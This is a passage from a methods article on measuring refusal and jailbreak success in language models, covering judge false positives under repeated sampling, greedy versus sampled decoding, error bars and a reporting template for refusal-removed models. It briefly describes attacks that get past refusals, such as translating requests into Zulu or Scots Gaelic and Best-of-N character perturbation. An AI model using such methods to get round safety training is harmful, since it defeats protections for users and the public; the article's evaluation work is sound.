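| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 50% |
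| Informal manual review | not reported | about 42% |

The zeros in the first column are consistent with the high figures in the second. If Qwen3-30B accepted 0.7% of the replies to every request, it would accept at least one of 100 replies for about half of the requests. At that rate, an evaluator who drew one reply for each of the 50 requests would see no successes in about 70% of tests. Reaching 100% on the keyword list takes a higher rate, but still a low one. If about 4% of replies contained none of the listed phrases, there would be an even chance that all 50 requests got at least one such reply among their 100.

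### Suppressed answers or incoherent text

The researchers leave open why repeated sampling found so many more successes. Safety training may have made harmful answers improbable without ruling them out, in which case enough samples will include some. Or sampling may have produced more incoherent replies, some of which the judges mistook for answers. The same doubt applies to the replies at T = 2.0 in the rerun of the 2023 Llama 2 experiment.

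Incoherent text clearly explains part of the keyword result. Some replies were jumbled text that included words from the request but didn't answer it. A keyword list accepts such a reply because it contains no refusal. In another part of the study, the researchers translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic to get past refusals. The keyword list scored this attack at 96.0% across three models, while Qwen3-30B scored it at 2.7%. Of one model's 50 final replies, 31 just translated the request back into English.

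Judging errors alone could explain the 50% figure. A judge that wrongly accepted only 0.7% of replies would produce it even if Llama 2 never complied, and nobody has measured Qwen3-30B's error rate on this task. The main evidence against this explanation is the manual review, which found a real success for about 21 of the 50 requests (42%) and largely agreed with Qwen3-30B on the requests it had counted as successes. If the review is right, Llama 2 gives harmful answers to about two in five of these requests when asked often enough, and most of the gap between 42% and 100% comes from the judges.

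The researchers favour this reading but call it a hypothesis, because the review relied on one person's subjective judgement, without a formal labelling procedure. The sampling settings also make it plausible, since gibberish should be much rarer at T = 0.8 with the least likely tokens excluded than at T = 2.0.

### How judge errors accumulate

Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts a share f of the replies that don't comply, and that its mistakes are independent. If the model never complies with a prompt, the at-least-one-of-K formula gives the chance that the judge still reports a success:

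1 − (1 − f)^K

If a judge mistakes 2% of refusals for compliance, and its errors are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 refusals is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. An evaluator would then report that repeated sampling had overcome refusal on nearly two thirds of the prompts, although the model had refused every time.

| False-positive rate | 1 reply | 10 replies | 50 replies | 100 replies |
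|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

The average over single replies is much less sensitive to false positives. If a share a of replies really complies and the judge recognises a share t of those, the measured average is t·a + f·(1 − a). False positives therefore add at most f, which is two percentage points in this example, however many replies the evaluator draws.

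Few judges have been tested well enough for an at-least-one rate over 50 replies. The judge's false-positive rate has to be no higher than about 0.1% to keep false successes to 5% of prompts. To be 95% confident of that rate, an evaluator would have to check the judge's verdicts on about 3,000 non-compliant replies by hand and find no false positives.

The same arithmetic applies to residual refusal. If a judge mislabels 2% of a refusal-removed model's answers as refusals, an evaluator who draws 50 replies per prompt will find at least one false refusal on about 64% of prompts. Keyword lists are especially risky because they counted many warnings in the edited models' answers as refusals.

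When successes on a prompt are rare, a larger share of them are false positives. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this for models that attempt mathematics problems many times while an imperfect checker marks the solutions. If a share a of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts a share f of the wrong attempts and a share ρ of all attempts, then the false share of its acceptances is f(1 − a)/ρ. With f at 0.5%, about 2% of acceptances are false when the checker accepts a fifth of the attempts, but about half are false when it accepts one in a hundred. Human experts rechecked samples of accepted solutions and found the same trend. Successes that an evaluator finds only by drawing many replies therefore most need rechecking.

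Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) documented the problem for attacks on refusal in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests and had people label 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had accepted as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round, but its counts and its description of the scores agree that harmless ones were more common.)

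One of their attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to the characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 times. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of replies it accepted that people confirmed as harmful.

Multiplying by precision is a rough correction. It can make the at-least-one rate too low, because a request whose first accepted reply was a false alarm might still have received a harmful answer later. Precision also can't be converted into the false-positive rate f, because people labelled only replies the judge had accepted. A judge could have 22% precision while wrongly accepting very few of the replies it graded, if real successes were even rarer.

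### Mistakes on similar replies

The 64% figure assumes that the judge has an independent 2% chance of error on every reply. But replies to the same request resemble one another. If a model tends to decline a request by discussing the history of the topic, and the judge mistakes one such reply for an answer, the judge will probably mistake the next one too. On another request, the model may always decline in words that the judge recognises as a refusal. The table compares three judges that all wrongly accept 2% of replies on average.

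| Where the judge makes mistakes | False success in 1 reply | At least one in 10 | At least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of replies to every request | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 20% of replies to a tenth of requests | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| All replies to 2% of requests | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A test on one reply per request can't distinguish between these judges. To find out how fast errors accumulate, an evaluator needs human labels for several replies to each request.

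Real judges make more mistakes on some requests than on others. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, Schwinn and colleagues found that four judges averaged below 60% accuracy overall, but 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. Errors are therefore likely to accumulate more slowly than the formula that assumes independent errors predicts, though the study doesn't show by how much.

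Errors that cluster in this way are also harder to remove. Adding more judges did not reliably help, because different judges often failed on the same replies. One judge was right on 54% of replies overall, but on only 17% of those that all the other judges got wrong. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

### Whether a few samples underestimate risk

Broadwater (April 2026) argues in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that ordinary benchmarks, which test each prompt one to three times, systematically underestimate how often models fail. Broadwater's repeated-sampling method, introduced in February in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows from engineers who run a component repeatedly to see how often it breaks.

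In the first test, a small Gemma model received each prompt 100 times. The average failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The second test compared four models on prompts from 18 risk categories. With three replies per prompt at temperature 0, 14.4% of replies failed on average, but 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. With 100 replies per prompt, still at temperature 0, the failure rate was 19.5% for the Gemma model and 7.8% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

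According to the April paper, the failure rate starts near zero with few replies and climbs until it levels off after 20 to 50 replies. An average failure rate should not rise with the number of replies. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, a test with three replies will show no failures 94% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. In the other 6%, the estimate is at least 33%, and the average over all tests is exactly 2%. Over many prompts, the high and low estimates tend to cancel, as with single answers in Larsen's study, so the overall failure rate is unbiased with any number of replies.

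Broadwater describes the first test differently in the revised version of the February paper. The average is already above zero with one reply, then shifts and settles as replies are added, as an unbiased but noisy estimate does.

The at-least-one rate rises with the number of replies. For all four models, fewer prompts were free of failures after repeated sampling than after three replies. The increase over the first three replies was modest, from 14.4% with one reply, where the rate equals the average, to 18.3% with three. It would have reached 37% if every prompt had failed equally often and independently. Most failures therefore came from prompts that failed repeatedly, as expected at temperature zero, and a single reply would usually have revealed those prompts.

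Broadwater also points to two models that looked alike in the three-reply test but not in the longer one. In the three-reply test, Gemma got 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 on a safety score from 0 to 1. The scoring takes off half a point for a missing refusal and a full point for a harmful or incoherent reply. Scoring the published labels from 100 replies the same way gives about 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. If both sets of scores are plain averages, the number of replies can't explain drops this large, so the tests probably differed in some other way, such as how they combined the replies.

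Incoherent text affects this comparison too, because Broadwater counts it as a failure. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also had to mark a harmless reply to a harmful request as a failure if it did not explicitly refuse.

| Share of replies at temperature zero | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| No explicit refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Incoherent | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| All failures | 19.5% | 7.8% |

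Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS overall, but 11 times as often when incoherent replies are excluded, because most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent. This may also explain why GPT-OSS's failure rate fell to about 3% at T = 0.8, while the other three models' rates hardly changed. Greedy decoding can make a model get stuck repeating itself, and sampling can end the repetition. An evaluator who saw only the total failure rate might conclude that a higher temperature had strengthened GPT-OSS's refusals.

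### Several verdicts on the same reply

Evaluators can also repeat the judging. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open models, with two versions of the classifier Llama Guard as judges. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict every time. With the judge at T = 0.5, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points.

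With the judge at temperature zero, the number of verdicts made no difference. At T = 1.0, requiring ten verdicts reduced one attack's success rate to 32%, compared with 86% when the judge ran at temperature zero. The paper's introduction describes this 54-point difference as inflation, but the results show a fall.

Randomness in a judge's verdicts lowers the measured success rate if the evaluator requires every verdict to be "harmful", and raises it if one such verdict is enough. Suppose a judge calls a borderline reply harmful 90% of the time. If it judges the same reply ten times, the chance that all ten verdicts are "harmful" is 0.9^10, or 35%, while the chance that at least one is "harmful" is almost 100%.

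The constant rates at temperature zero also suggest that all ten verdicts were on the same reply, since new replies would have differed. The 54 points therefore measure how much the judge's verdicts varied and give little information about whether the attack would work again.

Randomness in the models' replies had a smaller measured effect. Changing the attacked model's temperature from 0 to 1.0 changed success rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. Repeating an attack with a new seed usually changed them by 20 points or less, but by up to 50 in one case. These figures are imprecise because the evaluation used only ten prompts. With five seeds, each rate comes from 50 runs, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 18 points. The confidence intervals in an appendix are calculated as if there had been 1,000 prompts, which makes them far too narrow.

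Taking a majority of several verdicts is less extreme than requiring unanimity. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a single verdict from a language-model judge matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three verdicts, and 95% took eleven. On the questions where the judge's verdicts varied most, reaching 90% took 15.

If a judge at temperature zero wrongly labels a jumbled reply as a harmful answer, it will usually do so all ten times, and the reply will pass even the unanimity rule. More verdicts from the same judge therefore can't show whether Llama 2's extra successes were real answers.

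## What a report of refusal removal should count

An evaluator has to choose which refusal rate to report, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The same edited model can refuse 10% of prompts by one count and 46% by another, and both figures can be correct. The choice between them depends on the claim the figure is meant to support.

### Four claims about the same model

Suppose an evaluator tests a refusal-removed model on 100 harmful prompts at the settings its users have. This model, the "mixed model", refuses 90 of the prompts with probability 0.05 and the other 10 with probability 0.60. Suppose also that a second model, the "even model", refuses every prompt with probability 0.45. Assume that greedy decoding always gives the more probable outcome.

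| Count | Mixed model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy refusal rate | 10% | 0% |
| Mean sampled refusal rate | 10.5% | 45% |
| Prompts refused at least once in 10 replies | 46% | 99.7% |
| Prompts answered at least once in 10 replies | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Most of the 46% comes from the 90 prompts that the mixed model usually answers. Each has a 40% chance of at least one refusal in ten replies (1 − 0.95^10), so about 36 of them are added to the 10 prompts that the model is almost certain to refuse at least once.

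The claim that a model seldom refuses in use is about its mean sampled refusal rate at deployment settings. Multiplying that rate by the number of requests gives the expected number of refusals. For 100,000 requests like these, that is about 10,500 from the mixed model and 45,000 from the even one. The greedy rates rank the two models in the wrong order. The mix of requests also matters, because a benchmark counts every prompt once, while users make some kinds of request more often than others. If half of all real requests resembled the ten prompts that the mixed model tends to refuse, its refusal rate in use would be 32.5%.

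A report that claims a persistent user will get an answer should give the chance of at least one compliant reply in K tries, and state K. It could instead give the expected number of tries before the first answer. Larsen found that this number had a median of two and was five or fewer in 69% of cases. That calculation left out every request that a model had never answered in 20 runs, so it covers only requests already known to get an answer sometimes.

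"Refusal is gone" is the hardest claim to support because it requires an upper bound on the probability of refusal for each prompt, under every setting the claim covers. "Edit A removes more refusal than edit B" is often the easiest to support, and greedy decoding may be enough for it.

Real models show the same gap between an average and an at-least-one count. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two models at T = 0.2. They drew 5 replies per prompt in one run and 150 in a separate run.

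| Model | Unsafe replies, 5 per prompt | Unsafe replies, 150 per prompt | Prompts with any unsafe reply, 5 | Prompts with any unsafe reply, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.50% | 7.54% | 771 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63% | 0.63% | 84 | 290 |

Five replies were enough to estimate the average, but they missed about half of the Qwen prompts that failed in the longer run. Judge errors probably account for some of the later failures. One of the researchers checked 200 replies and confirmed 81% of those that the judge had marked as failures.

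### More prompts or more replies

A mean sampled rate has two sources of random error, the choice of prompts and the draw of replies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to separate them. Suppose an evaluator picks n prompts at random from a larger population and draws K independent replies to each. A prompt with refusal probability r gives an observed refusal share that varies around r with variance r(1 − r)/K. The probabilities themselves also vary from prompt to prompt. Adding the two parts and averaging over n prompts gives

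Var(mean) = (B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance of r between prompts and W is the average of r(1 − r) within them. Drawing more replies shrinks only the W part, while adding prompts shrinks both. For the mixed model, B is about 0.027 and W about 0.067.

| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Total replies | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
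| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

With 100 prompts, adding replies can't reduce the error much below 1.7 points. For a fixed total of nK replies, the variance is (KB + W)/(nK), which grows with K whenever prompts differ. So if a new prompt takes no more work than another reply, adding prompts is always the better way to estimate the mean. But if writing and checking a good prompt takes as much work as c replies, the best number of replies per prompt is √(cW/B), which is 7 for the mixed model when c is 20. In the even model B is zero, so extra replies to the same prompts reduce the error exactly as much as the same number of replies to new prompts.

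Sampling only one reply per prompt hides how refusal rates vary across prompts. A model that always refused 10.5% of prompts and never refused the rest would produce the same kind of single-reply data as the mixed model. Separating B from W takes at least two replies per prompt. NIST, the US standards agency, made a similar separation for 22 commercial models on three benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, a regression method that also estimates how hard each question is.

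The formula applies when the claim extends beyond the tested prompts. If the claim covers only those 100 prompts, B drops out and the mixed model's error is 2.6 points with one reply per prompt and 0.8 with ten. A report should therefore specify which population of prompts its claim covers.

Comparisons between edits change the balance again. Suppose that another edit of the same model lowers the two refusal probabilities from 0.05 and 0.60 to 0.03 and 0.55. The mean falls by 2.3 points, to 8.2%, while the greedy rate stays at 10%. If the evaluator subtracts the two models' results prompt by prompt, nearly all the variation between prompts cancels, because the same prompts are hard for both. Miller gives the variance of such a paired difference as

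(D + W_1/K_1 + W_2/K_2) / n

where D is the variance of the true differences between prompts, and the subscripts mark the two models. Here D is only 0.00008, so almost all the error comes from the replies. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 3.4 points at one reply each and 1.1 at ten. Without pairing, ten replies would leave it at 2.5. Twenty replies with pairing bring it to 0.8, enough to detect the 2.3-point gain more than four times in five.

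Extra replies are therefore most useful for comparing two similar edits on the same prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern across more than 100,000 pairs of models. At temperatures from 0.7 to 1, paired comparisons usually had more noise from replies than from questions. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for refusal.

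### What zero refusals can support

The upper bound from the unlearning tests works for refusal too. At 95% confidence, n independent trials without a refusal give

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten clean trials give a bound of about 26%, and 100 give about 3%. The scope of the bound depends on how the evaluator spread the trials over prompts.

- If all 100 replies answer one prompt, the 3% applies to that prompt and no other.
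- If they answer 100 prompts picked at random, the 3% applies to the mean refusal rate over the whole population of prompts. The model could still refuse a few prompts every time.
- If they are ten replies to each of ten prompts, the 3% applies to the average over those ten prompts. The bound for any one of them is 26%, and the evaluator has learned about only ten prompts from the population.

Counting repeated samples of a prompt as separate prompts can lead an evaluator to badly underestimate the refusal rate. Suppose a model always refuses a fifth of harmful prompts and never refuses the rest. Ten randomly chosen prompts will include none of that fifth about 11% of the time. If each prompt is sampled ten times, all 100 replies will then be answers, and an evaluator who counts them as 100 separate prompts will report a refusal rate of at most 3% when the true rate is 20%. With 100 different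 prompts, the chance of seeing no refusals is about one in five billion.

The same mistake makes error bars too narrow when some refusals do occur. If the evaluator draws ten replies to each of 100 prompts from the mixed model and treats them as 1,000 independent results, the standard error is 1.0 points instead of 1.8. Rewordings of one prompt cause a milder version of the problem, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse another. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of single paraphrases. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

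An evaluator who claims that refusal is gone needs to sample many replies to every prompt. If each of 100 prompts gives 100 replies without a refusal, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that none of those prompts has a refusal probability above 3%. A single prompt above that limit would have produced at least one refusal in more than 95% of such tests. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 replies per prompt, all without a refusal, or about 30,000 replies for each setting. The evaluator has to repeat the test at every temperature and truncation rule that the claim covers, since a rule such as top-p at 0.9 can exclude the refusing token altogether.

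An evaluator who can't generate that many replies can concentrate them on the prompts most likely to be refused. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the five-reply results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. For Qwen, the 10% of prompts ranked highest by this model contained 25.4% of the later failures, about 2.5 times as many as a random 10% would contain. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did nearly as well, at 2.4 times. An evaluator could look for residual refusals in the same way, starting with prompts that resemble those already refused. Replies gathered this way don't belong in the mean, because the evaluator chose the prompts for their high risk of refusal.

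### The case for greedy decoding

Drawing only one reply per prompt saves compute at any temperature. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater used about 1,800 tokens to generate and judge each reply, so a test of 100 prompts takes 180,000 tokens with one reply each and 1.8 million with ten. A single sampled reply takes the same compute as a greedy one and gives an unbiased estimate of the mean sampled rate.

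Greedy results are also nearly repeatable, as Larsen's reruns and Young's rescored models showed, which helps other researchers check a published figure. A sampled test can be almost as easy to rerun if the evaluator publishes the random seeds, software and hardware. Wang points out that fixing the seed, unlike lowering the temperature, doesn't change the expected score. A fixed seed doesn't help compare different models, because the same random draws lead to different text. Publishing the replies lets anyone recheck the labels without running the model.

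Miller advises against lowering the temperature to gain precision. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but it can increase the variance between questions. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between zero and one. Greedy decoding rounds each chance to zero or one, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. In another example, the chances range from one third to one, and the rounding also raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

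For the mixed model, a greedy test of 100 prompts estimates the result for the wider population of prompts with a standard error of 3.0 points, barely less than the 3.1 from one sampled reply per prompt. Sampling ten replies per prompt lowers the error to 1.8, whereas ten greedy replies leave it at 3.0. Wang observed this trade-off on a coding benchmark, where most of the noise came from the questions at T = 0.2 and from the replies at T = 0.8, but the total was similar.

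The best argument for greedy decoding is that it lets researchers compare edited models on a fixed set of prompts with almost no random error. It needs only one reply per prompt, so they can rank dozens of edits quickly. But this method ranks models by the number of prompts on which refusal is the more likely outcome. It therefore puts the even model ahead of the mixed one and does not detect the edit that lowered the mean by 2.3 points.

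The greedy refusal rate limits how high or low the mean sampled rate can be. If greedy decoding follows the more likely outcome on every prompt, a greedy refusal rate of g puts the mean sampled rate between g/2 and (1 + g)/2. A greedy rate of 90% therefore puts the sampled mean at 45% or more, and a greedy rate of 5% puts it at 52.5% or less. Sampling could reverse the order of two such models only if both refused nearly every prompt about half the time. For greedy rates of 10% and 0%, the ranges are 5% to 55% and 0% to 50%, which overlap too much to show almost anything about the order.

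Greedy decoding is reasonable for screening many edits and establishing large differences. Once only a few candidates remain, or if the claim is about what users will see, the evaluator should sample at the deployment settings. If users run the model at a temperature near zero, such as the 0.15 that Mistral suggests, greedy and sampled tests will usually agree.

### How many replies researchers recommend

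Published advice on the number of replies ranges from one to fifty per prompt, largely because the researchers want to estimate different things.

| Source | Replies per prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen | 1 under greedy decoding, 3 at low temperature, 5 at T = 0.7 or above, 10 when pooling temperatures | Matching the majority label |
| Miller | Enough to make W/K much smaller than B | A precise benchmark mean |
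| Broadwater | About 20 to 50 | A stable failure rate |
| *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* | Several, with no number given | Realistic behaviour under sampling |

Larsen's counts are based on agreement with a majority of the same replies, which can't show that three or five are enough. The paper's conclusion is looser and recommends at least three replies per prompt. Three or five replies also give only a rough estimate of a single prompt's refusal probability. After three replies without a refusal, the 95% upper bound on that probability is still 63%, and after five it is 45%. But one sampled reply per prompt would be enough to estimate the average over Larsen's 876 prompts.

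Miller's rule works for estimating a benchmark mean, but it isn't meant for finding rare refusals. With ten replies per prompt, W/K makes up about a fifth of the mixed model's variance, so more replies would make the mean only slightly more precise.

Broadwater chose 20 to 50 replies per prompt because the estimated failure rates settled in that range. But the error of a sampled rate keeps shrinking with the square root of the number of replies. Twenty replies without a failure give an upper bound of 14% on a prompt's failure rate, and fifty give 6%. It is safer to choose the number of replies that would give the bound the claim needs. Broadwater also suggests sampling until the estimate stabilises, but the usual confidence intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the number in advance.

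In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues focus more on how evaluators generate and judge replies. They recommend generating several replies under realistic settings, letting each run to its natural end, and judging each independently. They also recommend using more than one judge and checking perhaps 100 replies by hand. Two common judges, compared on more than five million replies, differed by up to 25 percentage points on particular attacks.

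Small details of the setup mattered nearly as much in their tests. The success rate of the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of chat template, number format and token filter, and it fell to 47% without a system prompt. A reader could easily mistake a change of that size for an effect of temperature.

Beyer and colleagues also argue against demanding too many prompts, because large tests are expensive, especially for university groups, and 50 prompts can be enough to show a big effect. In their example, 150 prompts with a 50% success rate give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%. That interval would be too wide to separate two similar edits but narrow enough to show that refusal had fallen from 95%.

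Chouldechova and colleagues say evaluators should define what they are measuring before considering sample size, and check that complying with the test prompts would actually be undesirable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that a safety guarantee should cover the cumulative chance of failure when someone keeps asking. For a model with refusal removed, the corresponding figure is the chance that a user gets at least one refusal over many requests.

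Official guidance does not specify most of this. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparable results, test conditions close to real use, and numbers of questions and repeats that balance statistical power against the budget. But it excludes refusal testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way. A draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is voluntary and covers benchmark tests in general.

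### A reporting template

The number of refusals for each prompt is more informative than any single rate. With ten labelled replies per prompt, a reader can calculate the mean, the at-least-one rate for any K up to ten, and an error bar that treats each prompt as one unit. A claim about an editing method, rather than one edited model, also needs several editing runs, given how much Young's results changed with a new seed.

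The original model should go through the same test twice to give a baseline, like Rath's, for changes due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds a margin, fixed in advance, within which a difference counts as no change.

The last column fills in the template for the mixed model, with invented settings and expected results.

| Item | What to report | Example |
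|---|---|---|
| Claim | The quantity and the prompts it covers | Mean sampled refusal rate for harmful requests of this kind |
| Settings | Temperature, truncation and their order, system prompt, chat template, number format, length limit, software | T = 1.0, no truncation, no system prompt, default template, 16-bit weights, replies run to their natural end |
| Samples | Prompts, replies per prompt, seeds, editing runs, standard error by prompt | 100 prompts, 10 replies each, one editing run; 10.5%, standard error 1.8 points |
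| Judge | Name, version and settings; errors on hand-checked replies from this model; share of incoherent replies | Two judges, with 200 replies from the edited model checked by hand |
| Original-model baseline | The unedited model's results on the same prompts, with the same settings and judge | Two runs of 10 replies per prompt |
| Per-prompt distribution | How many prompts the model refused never, sometimes and mostly | No refusals on 54 prompts, one to five on 40, six or more on 6 |
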